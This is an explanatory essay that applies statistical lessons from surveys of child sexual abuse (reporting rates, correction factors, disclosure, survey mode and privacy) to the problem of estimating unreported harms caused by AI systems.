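# Estimating unreported AI harms: lessons from surveys of child sexual abuse

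## Why reported cases undercount harm

Official records of child sexual abuse include only cases reported to the police, a child-protection agency or another authority. Most victims never tell any of these bodies. For about forty years, researchers have therefore surveyed samples of adults and young people about their experiences, and have tried to account for those who don't tell an interviewer either.

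Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is similarly hard to count. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice or a fraudster clones a relative's voice, the case enters a public record only if a victim complains, a journalist writes about it or a company publishes it. Nobody knows what share of cases is recorded. The methods abuse researchers have developed to estimate unreported cases, and the mistakes they have found in those methods, could help in estimating the rest.

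### What a count contains

Any count of reports obeys a simple identity:

reports = true cases × reporting rate

A report is a record of a harm that reaches an authority, a company or a public database. The reporting rate is the share of true cases that a given count includes. If 200 people suffer a harm and 30 of them complain to a regulator, the regulator's count has a reporting rate of 15%. Newspapers might cover four of the same 200 cases, a rate of 2%. The number of true cases is exposure (the amount of use or contact through which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held) multiplied by the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. A rising count can therefore result from more harm per use, more use or more reporting, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

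In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these terms for conversations in which American users raise suicidal thoughts or self-harm with a chatbot. They estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third. These figures are uncertain because they apply OpenAI's published percentages for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms drawn mostly from news, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Someone reading only the database would see a sixfold rise, but by these estimates total harm rose by two thirds and harm per conversation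 fell by more than two fifths.

Dividing reported incidents by exposure adjusts for how much a system is used, but it doesn't separate the rate of harm from the rate of reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this adjustment for self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. The monthly number of incidents in the news-based database held steady while incidents per million miles fell slightly, though the decline could have been chance (p = 0.274). Even a clear decline would have been ambiguous, because journalists might have lost interest in minor crashes. There is some reason to doubt the news record, since the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the mandatory reports had as many as 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were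 barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Reporting rates change, sometimes quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, acknowledges that public attention to AI generates reports, so incidents appear to grow with use whether or not they do. Crime statistics have long had the same problem. Police in England and Wales recorded 11% more sexual offences in the year to March 2025 than in the year before. The UK's Office for National Statistics, in *Sexual offences prevalence and trends* (2025), attributes over half of that increase to two offences created by a new law. Its household survey found no significant change in sexual assault over the same year.

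### Two silences

Surveys can find victims who are missing from official records, because respondents need not have told anyone before, although some victims stay silent in surveys too. Karsna and Cain (2026), in *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse*, analyse a survey in which about 25,000 adults in England and Wales answered questions privately on a tablet computer. Among those who said they had experienced abuse in childhood, only 9% of the women and 4% of the men had told the police at the time, and about 53% of the women and 71% of the men had told no one at all. *Understanding the Scope of Child Sexual Abuse*, a review from RTI Press, cites a similar result from a large birth cohort, in which more than 25% of the adults surveyed said they had experienced abuse but fewer than 6% of the cases had reached the responsible authority.

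Survey researchers often write that a respondent "reported" abuse when they mean only that she answered yes to an on-screen question, and Karsna and Cain add a note explaining this usage. It is clearer to reserve "report" for a record that reaches an authority, a company or a public database, and to call any act of telling, whether to a friend, a police officer or an interviewer, a "disclosure".

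Victims' silence in surveys is harder to measure, because a survey can't directly identify people who answer no when the true answer is yes. Tapp and Coen (2025), statisticians who run the main American crime survey, caution in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that their estimates may leave out crimes that respondents did not mention to interviewers. The size of the omission has to be inferred. In the survey from England and Wales, 13.9% of women and 4.1% of men said they had experienced abuse as children, yet Karsna and Cain estimate the true figures for children there at 20% of girls and 10% of boys or more. They base this partly on the youngest adults in the survey, of whom 21.7% of women and 4.5% of men said yes, and partly on an international review with higher figures for Northern Europe. Their estimate for girls is close to the figure for young women, but their estimate for boys is more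 than double the figure for young men. Young men not disclosing abuse in the survey could explain that gap, but so could differences between the questions and samples that the review pooled.

### Measures and corrections

Prevalence is the share of a population that has experienced a harm, either ever or within a stated period. If 60 in 1,000 adults have ever lost money to a cloned voice, lifetime prevalence is 6%. Incidence is the number of new cases in a stated period. If those 1,000 adults suffer 15 new losses this year, incidence is 15 per 1,000. Incidence can exceed prevalence over the same period because some people are harmed more than once. Tapp and Coen report 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 Americans aged 12 or over in 2024, but only 14.5 victims per 1,000. The true incidence of child abuse is hard to measure because an agency's first contact with a case may not be the first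 time the abuse occurred.

Two further measures describe the quality of a survey's answers. Sensitivity is the share of people who had the experience and say so when asked. Specificity is the share of people who did not have it and correctly say no. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 had the experience. With a sensitivity of 70%, 70 of them say yes. With a specificity of 99%, 9 of the other 900 say yes by mistake, through misreading the question or remembering something that does not fit the definition. The survey then shows 7.9% where the truth is 10%. Anyone who knows both measures can work backwards:

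true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.069 ÷ 0.69, or 10%. The calculation requires knowing both sensitivity and specificity. When a harm is rare, even slightly imperfect specificity can make a survey greatly overestimate it. If 100 people in 100,000 had the experience, the same survey would collect 70 correct yeses and 999 mistaken ones, and would show a prevalence more than ten times too high.

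To estimate the true total from a count of reported cases, one multiplies the count by a correction factor, which is one divided by the reporting rate. If 15% of cases are reported, the factor is about 6.7. Epidemiologists use the same method for infections. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, give the example of 1,000 cases notified to a health agency. If clinics report only 55% of the infected patients they see, those 1,000 cases represent about 1,800 patients. If only 60% of people with symptoms go to a clinic, about 3,000 people have symptoms. And if 90% of infections cause symptoms, there are about 3,300 infections. Each loss has its own factor, and the factors are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too. For salmonella in the United Kingdom alone, the overall factors that Gibbons and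 colleagues collected range from 3.2 to 40, depending on the study and its method.

The two figures used to calculate a factor must also measure the same thing. Karsna and Cain estimate that at least 500,000 children a year in England and Wales experience in-person contact abuse, and the police there recorded 103,547 child sexual abuse offences in 2024/25. The ratio of these figures, about one in five, is not the share of cases that reach the police, because the first counts children and the second counts offences. About 42,000 of those offences also concern images, which the first figure excludes.

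### One factor for two groups

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 women and 10,000 men, 1,000 of the women and 800 of the men suffer some harm in one year. Of those harmed, 10% of the women and 4% of the men report it to an authority, which is close to the rates Karsna and Cain give for telling the police. The authority receives 100 reports from women and 32 from men, 132 in all.

Suppose an analyst learns from another source that the true total is 1,800. The overall reporting rate is then 132 ÷ 1,800, or 7.3%, and multiplying the reports by a correction factor of about 13.6 recovers the total. But applying that factor to each sex gives about 1,364 women and 436 men, which overstates the women by more than a third and misses nearly half of the men. A single factor keeps the ratio of women to men at about three to one, as it was in the reports, when the true ratio is five to four. To recover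 the true counts of 1,000 women and 800 men, the analyst needs a factor of 10 for women and 25 for men.

A single factor is good enough for estimating the total only while the mix of victims stays the same. The overall reporting rate of 7.3% is an average of the rates for women (10%) and men (4%), weighted by each sex's share of the true cases, so it changes when those shares change. In the table below, each sex's reporting rate stays constant, and the analyst keeps using the factor from the first year.

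| Year | Women harmed | Men harmed | True total | Reports | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 132 | 1,800 |
| Second | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 120 | 1,636 |
| Third | 1,200 | 500 | 1,700 | 140 | 1,909 |

In the second year the estimate falls by 9%, although the total has not changed. In the third it rises above its starting point, although fewer people were harmed than in either earlier year. The trend is wrong even though each group's bias in the table stays the same. This limits a common defence of biased counts, that a stable bias cancels out when comparing two periods. Mengesha and colleagues also make this defence, with the proper conditions attached.

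The overall reporting rate can stay stable while the rates for individual crimes change sharply. Tapp and Coen found that Americans reported 44.7% of violent victimizations to the police in 2023 and 47.9% in 2024, which was not a significant change. Over the same period, the rate for robbery rose from 42.4% to 73.4%, while the rate for rape and sexual assault fell from 46.0% to 23.6%. Multiplying the reported rapes and sexual assaults by the overall factor for 2024, about 2.1, would give a total of roughly 276,000, but the survey estimate is 561,000. The 2024 sample was half the usual size and some of the change in the robbery and sexual assault rates may be noise, but both changes were statistically significant.

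Reporting is selective when some kinds of victim or harm are reported at a higher rate than others. Recorded cases then give a wrong picture of who is harmed and how, as well as how many. Rape makes up 34% of the sexual offences recorded by police in England and Wales, but about 7% of the victims identified in Office for National Statistics surveys. *Understanding the Scope of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that strangers and physical injury are more common in reported cases than in unreported ones, and that boys and men are less likely to disclose. Gibbons and colleagues therefore recommend separate correction factors by age and sex, but their search of the literature on two common infections found none specific to sex.

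The analyst in the example most likely got the true total from a survey, but some harmed people don't disclose in surveys either. Suppose 80% of the harmed women and 50% of the harmed men tell the interviewer, and nobody says yes by mistake. The survey then finds 800 women and 400 men. Compared with the 100 and 32 reports, this gives correction factors of 8 and 12.5, which only raise the reports to the survey's figures. The result looks corrected but still omits half of the men. Reaching the true totals of 1,000 and 800 takes further factors of 1.25 for women and 2 for men, which can't be calculated from the survey's answers alone. Low reporting rates also make the estimate sensitive to small errors in the rate. If the true reporting rate for men could be anywhere between 3% and 5%, the same 32 reports could represent anywhere from 640 to 1,067 men.

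### What a correction for AI harms would need

A usable correction therefore needs a reporting rate for each relevant group, the exposure behind the cases, and, if the rate comes from a survey, that survey's sensitivity and specificity. After decades of work, abuse researchers have some of this information, but less is available for AI harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories and found that all of them had come through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none was a child's own account. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone could report, so the record probably underrepresents them. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound on harm and argue that surveys or company data must be used instead when a harm is very common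 or too private to report.

AI adds the difficulty of attribution, or judging whether an AI system played a part in a harm. People who experienced abuse do not always recognise it as abuse. Among those in the England and Wales survey who had told no one, 19% of the women and 24% of the men said they had not known at the time that it was wrong. But they can usually answer a plain question about what happened. Someone refused a bank loan because of a model's score may never learn that a model was involved, and so could not report it even to a skilled interviewer. Some of the quantities needed for a correction may therefore be measurable for some AI harms and victims but not for others, which leaves open how far a corrected figure would still be from the truth.

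## Retrospective surveys of child sexual abuse

A retrospective survey asks people about past events. Retrospective surveys of child sexual abuse usually ask adults about their childhood, and their results vary widely. *It should not hurt to be a child* (Stoltenborgh, 2012) cites published prevalence estimates from 0.1% to 71%. Differences between populations are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Much of the variation comes from researchers' choices about whom to ask, how to ask, and which ages, acts and perpetrators to count.

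Stoltenborgh and three colleagues pooled 331 samples from 217 publications in the meta-analysis *A global perspective on child sexual abuse* (2011), which is reprinted as a chapter of her thesis. In the studies based on people's own answers, 127 per 1,000 reported abuse, with a rate of 180 per 1,000 among women and girls and 76 per 1,000 among men and boys. The chapter also groups the studies by design, which gives a rough idea of how much each design choice affects the rate.

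### What to ask

The simplest question, "Were you ever sexually abused?", leaves the definition to the respondent. Someone may remember exactly what happened and still answer no because they don't think of it as abuse. Researchers therefore ask in neutral words whether particular things happened, and decide afterwards which answers count as abuse. According to *Understanding the Scope of Child Sexual Abuse*, studies consistently get higher rates from specific questions than from questions that use the label "abuse". However, *A review of international survey methodology on child sexual abuse* (Radford, 2018) found loaded, ambiguous or unspecific wording in 12 of the 29 survey designs it examined from outside England and Wales.

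The number of questions also affects measured prevalence, since each one covers another kind of experience and gives the respondent another chance to remember. In Stoltenborgh's tables, prevalence among women was 12.0% in studies that asked fewer than three questions, 19.9% in those that asked three to seven, and 22.5% in those that asked eight or more. The differences among men were not statistically significant. Radford lists 14 areas of sexual abuse that a survey might ask about, but even the most comprehensive designs covered only nine or ten.

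Comparisons between studies can mislead. Some surveys count an experience only if the perpetrator was older than the victim by a set margin, usually five years. This rule can only remove cases, yet studies that used it found higher rates of abuse than studies that didn't, 22.0% against 16.7% for women and 12.9% against 6.2% for men. Similarly, studies that counted abuse up to age 14 found a rate of 28.8% among women, while studies that counted up to age 18 found 18.7%, even though the higher limit includes all the cases under the lower one. The studies must have differed in other ways that outweighed the effects of these rules.

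It is safer to compare two age limits by applying both to the same survey answers. *Sexual Abuse and Assault in a Large National Sample* (Gewirtz-Meydan and Finkelhor, 2019) combined three American telephone surveys covering 13,052 children, in which 5.6% of girls and 1.9% of boys had experienced contact abuse. The earliest abuse happened between the ages of 14 and 17 for 49.0% of those girls and 27.4% of those boys, so counting only abuse before age 14 would reduce the ratio of abused girls to abused boys from about three to one to about two to one.

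### Whom to ask, and how

Surveys of adults cover the whole of childhood, whereas most of the children in those American surveys still had years of it ahead of them. Among the 17-year-olds alone, 26.6% of girls and 5.1% of boys had experienced abuse. Children may also be less willing to disclose abuse within the family while they still live at home, which *Understanding the Scope of Child Sexual Abuse* offers as an explanation for the low rates of such abuse in surveys of children. The disadvantage of surveying adults is that the information is old. A 60-year-old surveyed in 2021 was a child in the 1960s and 1970s.

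To represent a population, researchers draw a random sample, which consists of people chosen by chance. A convenience sample instead consists of people who are easy to reach, such as students. Stoltenborgh found a prevalence of 10.3% among men in convenience samples and 5.2% in random ones. The difference for women was small. Large studies also found a lower prevalence than small ones, with 13.0% against 22.0% for women. She tentatively concludes that the lower estimates may be more accurate, because they come from better-designed studies.

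That conclusion is doubtful, because the large studies tended to ask fewer questions. In her data, studies that asked women fewer than three questions averaged about 2,200 participants, while those that asked eight or more averaged about 570. A large random sample that answers one vague question may give a very precise estimate that is still too low. Stoltenborgh also suggests that self-reports may overstate prevalence, but she cites a widely accepted view in research on rape that concealment threatens accuracy more than fabrication does.

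Survey mode, meaning how people receive and answer the questions, raises the same difficulty. In the pooled studies of women, paper questionnaires gave the highest rate (19.7%), followed by face-to-face interviews (17.4%), telephone interviews (13.8%) and computer questionnaires (9.7%, from only five studies). But Radford cites a national survey of 9,730 young South Africans in which rates were highest among those who answered alone at a computer. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to modes can separate the effect of privacy from the other differences between surveys.

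Researchers try to protect respondents however they conduct a survey. In the American surveys, interviewers told young people to find a private and safe place and let them stop and resume later. Most questions needed only a yes or no, so anyone listening in would learn little. If a child described a serious threat or continuing abuse, a clinician called back and stayed in touch until someone local had dealt with it.

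### The Australian Child Maltreatment Study

*The Australian Child Maltreatment Study (ACMS)* (Haslam, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) describes a recent, carefully designed national survey in Australia. A computer generated mobile phone numbers at random. The researchers texted each number about the study, and interviewers then called up to eight times. Between April and October 2021 they interviewed 8,503 people aged 16 or over, including 3,500 aged 16 to 24 so that a later survey could detect changes among young people. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national population by age, gender, education and several other characteristics.

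The estimate of sexual abuse is based on four yes-or-no questions about events before age 18, one on non-contact abuse and three on contact abuse. Answering yes to any of them counted as sexual abuse. Interviewers then asked who had done it and recorded the type of perpetrator using a list of 42 codes. They also asked about sexual harassment and, for the youngest group, two forms of online victimisation, but the researchers left those answers out of the estimate.

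Mathews, Pacella and colleagues (2023) report in *The prevalence of child maltreatment in Australia* that 37.3% of women and 18.8% of men had experienced sexual abuse. They also give results for narrower definitions, so readers can compare definitions with the same respondents, survey mode and questions.

| What counts as abuse | Everyone | Women | Men | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
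| Contact or non-contact, by anyone | 28.5% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.0 |
| Contact only, by anyone | 23.7% | 32.4% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| Contact or non-contact, by adult family members | 7.8% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 3.7 |
| Contact only, by adult family members | 6.7% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 4.0 |

The narrowest definition cuts the total by three quarters and doubles the ratio of women to men. Which perpetrators a survey asks about can also reverse a trend. *Child sexual abuse by different classes and types of perpetrator* (Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2023) found that 20.6% of people aged 45 or over had experienced abuse by an adult, compared with 11.7% of those aged 16 to 24. For abuse by adolescents, the figures were 12.1% and 18.2%. A survey that asked only about adults would therefore show abuse falling by more than two fifths from the older group to the younger, while one that asked only about adolescents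 would show it rising by half. Four of the designs Radford reviewed asked only about parents and other adults.

The Australian rates are far above the 13.9% of women and 4.1% of men that Karsna and Cain report for England and Wales. The countries may differ, but Mathews and colleagues cite a British study with questions similar to theirs that found 24.1%, so differences in the questions probably account for much of the gap. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that one in eight women and one in eleven men worldwide had experienced rape or sexual assault in childhood. The closest Australian figures are those for contact abuse, 32.4% of women and 14.2% of men. The broader Australian rates of 37.3% and 18.8% are not comparable with UNICEF's. Another meta-analysis, *The current prevalence of child sexual abuse world-wide*, gives separate estimates for four types of abuse, ranging from 8% to 31% for girls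 and from 3% to 17% for boys.

The main weakness of the Australian study is its response rate. Interviewers reached an estimated 60,803 eligible people, and 14% of them completed the survey. The rate was 4% when counting eligible people who never answered the phone. Experience of abuse could make people more or less willing to take part. Haslam and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing people who agreed at the first call with people who needed several, and found no significant difference in rates of maltreatment.

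That result is reassuring about people who are hard to reach, but it is weak evidence about people who refuse. An estimated 52,300 eligible people declined, about six for each person interviewed. If 20% of them had experienced abuse, the rate among everyone the interviewers reached would be about 21%, well below the published 28.5%. In one slight sign of a difference, about 18% of respondents described their health as fair or poor, compared with 15% in a government health survey in 2017. Perhaps people with more troubled histories were more willing to talk, though the pandemic could also explain the higher figure.

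The interviews seem to have caused little distress. Interviewers raised 77 alerts about upset respondents, fewer than one per hundred interviews, and none of these people needed intensive help. A psychologist telephoned 59 respondents aged 16 or 17 who might still have been at risk, and found that none needed a referral. Three participants complained, but not about the questions on abuse.

### Lifetime surveys and yearly counts

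Besides self-report studies, the 2011 meta-analysis pooled eight informant studies, which count the cases known to professionals who work with children. The informant studies gave a rate of 4 per 1,000, compared with 127 per 1,000 in the self-report studies. The self-report rate is about 32 times higher, but this doesn't necessarily mean that professionals learn of one case in 32, so the ratio may not be a sound correction factor.

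But the two figures cover different lengths of time. Stoltenborgh notes that four of the eight informant studies counted only cases from the past year, while most self-report studies covered all of childhood. Her group's later review, *The Prevalence of Child Maltreatment across the Globe* (Stoltenborgh, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, 2015), describes the informant studies as mainly covering one year.

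The correction factor depends heavily on how often professionals notice the same child in more than one year. As a simplified example, suppose they notice 4 children in every 1,000 each year and never notice the same child in two different years. Over an 18-year childhood they would notice 72 per 1,000, and the correction factor would be 127 ÷ 72, or about 1.8. If they instead noticed each child in three different years, they would notice 24 different children per 1,000, and the factor would be about 5.3. The data are not enough to choose between these factors.

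The informant rate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 15 per 1,000, which alone would allow ratios from about 8 to 127. The two sets of studies also covered different populations and periods, so the cases that professionals miss do not explain all of the difference between them. The combined sample of 9.9 million people does not help, because 9.5 million of them were in the eight informant studies. Stoltenborgh recommends using both methods on a single national sample, so that the two figures describe the same population.

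### Who had told anyone

A survey can also produce a reporting rate directly if interviewers ask everyone who describes abuse whether they had told anyone before, whom they told and when. The number of cases and the number disclosed earlier then come from the same people, under the same definition of abuse.

In the Australian study, 54.8% of those who had experienced abuse had told someone before the interview, and 45.2% had told nobody (Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2024, *Disclosure and non-disclosure of childhood sexual abuse in Australia*). Women were more likely than men to have told someone. Other surveys found somewhat higher rates of telling. Among Swedish students in their final years of school, 62% of those who had experienced abuse had told someone, according to *Disclosure of child sexual abuse*, a summary by the Australian charity Bravehearts. A 2013 academic review with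 the same main title describes two older American surveys in which only 26% of adolescents and 28% of adults had never told anyone. The American adults had all experienced rape, but severity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since in Australia between 47% and 58% of people had told someone, whatever the type of abuse.

In Australia, 70.5% of people aged 16 to 24 who described abuse had told someone, compared with 46.2% of those aged 45 or over, who had had decades longer to do so. Mathews and colleagues see this as progress in how society understands abuse. Young people who have never told anyone may also be especially unlikely to tell an interviewer, which would leave them out of the calculation. In either case, a rate averaged over all adults would be a poor guide to how many of today's children tell someone.

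Many people disclose abuse too late to be included in a yearly count. In *Characteristics of first disclosure of child sexual abuse*, Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues (2025) found that, among Australians who had told someone, 45.6% first did so within a year. They were only a quarter of all those who had experienced abuse. The median delay was one year, but the average was 7.1 years because some people waited decades.

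The first person they told was usually someone close to them, such as their mother (30.9%) or a friend (24.9%). Of all who had experienced abuse, including those who never told anyone, about 17% told their mother first. Bravehearts reports that when researchers asked children aged 10 to 18 what they would do in an imagined unsafe situation with an adult, 69% said they would tell their mother. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the Australians may have told their mothers later, but the gap is a reason not to estimate reporting rates from what people say they would do.

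Far fewer cases reach the police than are disclosed to anyone. Gewirtz-Meydan and Finkelhor put the share reaching the police at 19.1% for the American children, which implies a correction factor of about 5. But caregivers answered for children under ten, so a young child's case could enter the survey only if the caregiver already knew of it. Among those aged 10 to 17, no parent or other adult had learned of 66.3% of the episodes. The paper also gives police figures by sex, 9.7% for boys and 8.5% for girls, which cannot average to 19.1% and may describe a narrower group. These figures would imply a factor of about 11 and are closer to those for England and Wales, where 9% of women and 4% of men had told the police.

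### Cases that surveys miss

Surveys miss some people entirely. The Australian interviewers excluded anyone whose English was too poor for the interview, and household surveys usually miss people in prisons and other institutions. Researchers can reach such groups if they set out to, as they did in an American survey of young people in custody. Even a large national sample contains few members of small minorities. Radford found that researchers often merge these minorities into one broad category, which hides the differences between them.

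Others answer no because they have forgotten, particularly if the abuse happened early in childhood. Follow-up studies of people with documented histories of abuse give some idea of how common this is. Specific questions also miss some people who never regarded the event as wrong. Two of the four Australian questions are about things people did "when they shouldn't have", and the other two are about force, so respondents still have to judge what happened to them.

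Finally, some people remember and understand what happened but choose not to tell the interviewer. Open refusals are rare and easy to count. Between 65 and 77 Australians declined to answer each question on sexual abuse, and the researchers recorded them as not having experienced it. If the same people declined every time, counting them as victims would raise the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

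False denials probably distort the reporting rate as well as the estimate of prevalence, since people who hide abuse from an interviewer are less likely to have gone to the police. Suppose 1,000 people have experienced abuse, 700 of them tell the interviewer, and 70 of those 700 had told the police. The survey gives a reporting rate of 10% and a correction factor of 10. If only 3 of the other 300 had told the police, the true rate is 7.3% and the correction factor should be 13.7.

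## Tests of privacy in interviews, and a global correction built on them

People who conceal abuse from an interviewer may worry about the interviewer's reaction or about what will happen next. If so, more people should say yes when asked more privately. The increase is a rough estimate of how much the less private survey missed. It will be too low if some people conceal abuse even in private, and too high if the private method leads some people to say yes by mistake.

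Researchers can test whether privacy affects disclosure in two ways. They can randomly assign people to an interviewer or a private questionnaire and compare the rates of disclosure. A clear difference must come from the method, but each person answers only once, so researchers can't tell who concealed what. They can also ask the same people twice, once aloud and once in private. This can identify people whose answers change, although the first answer may affect the second.

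### An interview followed by a card

The World Health Organization (WHO) asked women twice about sexual abuse in childhood in a study of violence against women in several countries, published in 2005. An interviewer asked each woman aloud. The woman also marked a card with pictures standing for yes and no, and put it in a sealed envelope or in a bag full of other cards. She did not need to be able to read, and the interviewer never saw her answer. A shared bag yields only a total, so researchers can see whether more women said yes on the cards than aloud, but not which women.

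Barr, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Methods to increase reporting of childhood sexual abuse in surveys*, adapted the card for 3,843 pupils at 42 primary schools in one Ugandan district. Interviewers spoke to the children within sight of other people but out of earshot. They asked several questions about forced sex and, partway through, handed over a card showing a happy face and a sad face. The child marked the sad face if forced sex had ever happened to them and the happy face if it had not, then sealed the card in their own envelope out of the interviewer's view. After the child left, the team wrote an identification number on the envelope so that they could match the card to the child's spoken answers.

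| | Girls (2,116) | Boys (1,727) | All (3,843) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to the interviewer | 40 (1.9%) | 2 (0.1%) | 42 (1.1%) |
| Said yes on the card | 163 (7.7%) | 105 (6.1%) | 268 (7.0%) |

About 35 of the 268 children who marked the sad face also said yes aloud. Barr and colleagues treat the card as the true answer, so they put the interview's sensitivity at 13.1%. On that assumption, the interviews missed at least three quarters of the affected girls and 98% of the affected boys.

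Differences between samples cannot explain the gap, because the same children answered both ways. But this was not a randomised experiment, and the two methods differed in more than privacy. The interviewer asked six questions about particular kinds of people, such as school staff, while the card had one general question. Asking more questions normally raises disclosure, so this difference probably lowered disclosure on the card relative to the interview.

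The consequences of saying yes differed too. Each child had heard in advance that an interviewer who thought the child was in danger would have to refer the case to local child protection officers. Some children may have kept quiet to avoid a referral rather than because they minded the interviewer knowing. The gap therefore combines the effects of privacy and expected consequences, and it might be smaller in a survey whose interviewers make no referrals.

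The card also produces errors. About seven of the 42 children who said yes aloud did not clearly mark the sad face. They had been willing to tell an interviewer, so some of them probably misunderstood the card or marked it wrongly. Mistakes in the other direction would distort the results more, because far more children had nothing to disclose. If 2% of those children marked the wrong face, about 73 of the 268 sad faces would be mistakes. Barr and colleagues argue that stigma makes children unlikely to exaggerate, but it does not stop them from marking the wrong face by accident.

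Some evidence suggests that the children understood the task. In a pilot, the researchers used the faces to ask children whether they had ever had malaria, which is common in the area, and the children understood which face meant yes. In the main study, children who told the interviewer about other forms of sexual violence were more likely to mark the sad face, which would not happen if they marked the cards at random. At least some of the extra yeses are therefore real, but the study can't show how many.

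### Comparisons with smaller or mixed effects

More privacy does not always produce more disclosure. In one older comparison of survey methods, the rates at which adults disclosed childhood sexual or physical abuse did not differ significantly between methods, even though participants considered a computer the most confidential method and a face-to-face interview the least desirable.

*Using ACASI to measure gender based violence in Ugandan primary schools* describes the research on survey mode as mixed, with results that depend on context and study design. In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), respondents listen to recorded questions and enter their own answers. Cantor's presentation on American research into ACASI gives some evidence that the people at highest risk may disclose more rapes this way. There were differences among young women in a volunteer sample, and a significant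 effect on disclosures of "other unwanted sexual contact". This is much weaker than the sixfold difference in Uganda.

Answering on a computer is not always private either. In the American research, about a third of people who used the audio method had someone else in the room, most often children. Respondents disclosed significantly fewer incidents from the past year when children were present, though Cantor cautions that the analysis still needed to control for other differences. The setting may also matter, since in the South African survey that Radford cites, the rates among those who answered at a computer were highest in schools.

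Interviewers can inhibit people, but a good one can also build trust, explain a question and prompt someone who is unsure. Replacing interviewers with cards or computers may therefore lose some disclosures while gaining others, and the balance could differ between a Ugandan classroom and an American living room. This is a problem for applying one correction to surveys from many countries.

### The sources for a global estimate

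Cagney, Spencer and colleagues (2025) attempted such a correction in *Prevalence of sexual violence against children and age at first exposure*, published in *The Lancet*. They estimate prevalence in 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2023, counting unwanted sexual contact before age 18 but excluding online abuse.

The researchers searched three international databases for surveys that represented a country or a large region of one and relied on people's own answers. They excluded police and administrative records because such records miss too many cases. They found 460 sources, of which 451 had data on women and girls, from 141 countries, and only 195 had data on men and boys, from 77 countries. They found no data for 63 of the 204 places and no data on males for 127.

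### The adjustment for definitions

Many of these surveys used a broader or narrower definition than Cagney and colleagues wanted. To measure how much each difference affects the results, they used studies that had applied more than one definition to the same respondents. This avoids the misleading comparisons between surveys in Stoltenborgh's pooled data.

A regression turned these comparisons into a coefficient for each alternative definition. A positive coefficient means that the definition captures more cases than the standard one, so the figure from a survey that used it must be lowered. The article does not state the scale of the coefficients. In such regressions they are usually logarithms of a ratio, either of two prevalences or of two odds (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no). The last column of the table assumes they are logarithms of a ratio of prevalences.

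| Definition in the survey | Coefficient | Multiply the survey's figure by |
|---|---|---|
| Includes non-contact abuse | 0.434 | 0.65 |
| Intercourse only | −0.426 | 1.53 |
| Before age 16 | −0.455 | 1.58 |
| Before age 12 | −1.279 | 3.59 |

Whether the coefficient is the logarithm of a prevalence ratio or of an odds ratio matters most for large adjustments. If a survey finds that 10% of women experienced abuse before age 12, the adjusted figure for abuse before 18 is 36% using a prevalence ratio and 29% using an odds ratio. If a survey finds 20% with non-contact abuse included, the adjusted figures are 13% and 14%, respectively.

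An average adjustment can also be wrong for a particular country. In the Australian Child Maltreatment Study, 37.3% of women had experienced contact or non-contact abuse, and 32.4% had experienced contact abuse. If only the first figure were available, this adjustment would estimate contact abuse at between 24% and 28%, depending on the scale, which is at least four percentage points below the measured figure. Such errors may cancel out across many countries, but they make comparisons between individual countries less reliable.

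### The adjustment for disclosure

The next step deals with survey mode. Cagney and colleagues modelled how the prevalence found in face-to-face interviews relates to the prevalence found with confidential answers. They relied mainly on the WHO study and on national surveys of violence against women that used the same methods. They then used the results to transform the survey data linearly, which in general form means:

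confidential prevalence = a + b × face-to-face prevalence

The article does not give values for *a* and *b*, so this example uses invented values of 4 percentage points for *a* and 1.2 for *b*. A survey that found 10% face to face would then become 16%, which is 1.6 times as high, and one that found 2% would become 6.4%, which is 3.2 times as high. Multiplying by 1.6 alone would also give 16% for the first survey, but only 3.2% for the second. Whether the correction adds a constant therefore matters most where few people disclose face to face.

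The Ugandan results show how much can depend on this choice. Suppose researchers had both kinds of answer from the girls but only the interviews with the boys. Among girls, the card gave about 4.1 times the prevalence found in interviews, an increase of 5.8 percentage points. Multiplying the boys' interview figure by 4.1 would give about 0.5%, while adding 5.8 points would give 5.9%. The second estimate is very close to the 6.1% of boys who marked the sad face.

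This seems to favour a correction that adds a constant, but mistakes in marking the card could produce the same pattern, since they would also add roughly the same number of points to every group, whatever its true prevalence. A regression on group totals can't distinguish concealed cases from mistaken marks, because both raise *a*. Treating the whole increase as hidden abuse requires assuming that the confidential answers are close to the truth.

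Another problem is that the sources Cagney and colleagues name for the adjustment are mainly studies of women. The article describes a single relationship between the two kinds of answer and does not explain whether the researchers treated men's surveys differently. If men conceal more than women do in interviews, a relationship estimated from women would correct the male figures too little. In Uganda, the interviews missed a far larger share of the boys than of the girls.

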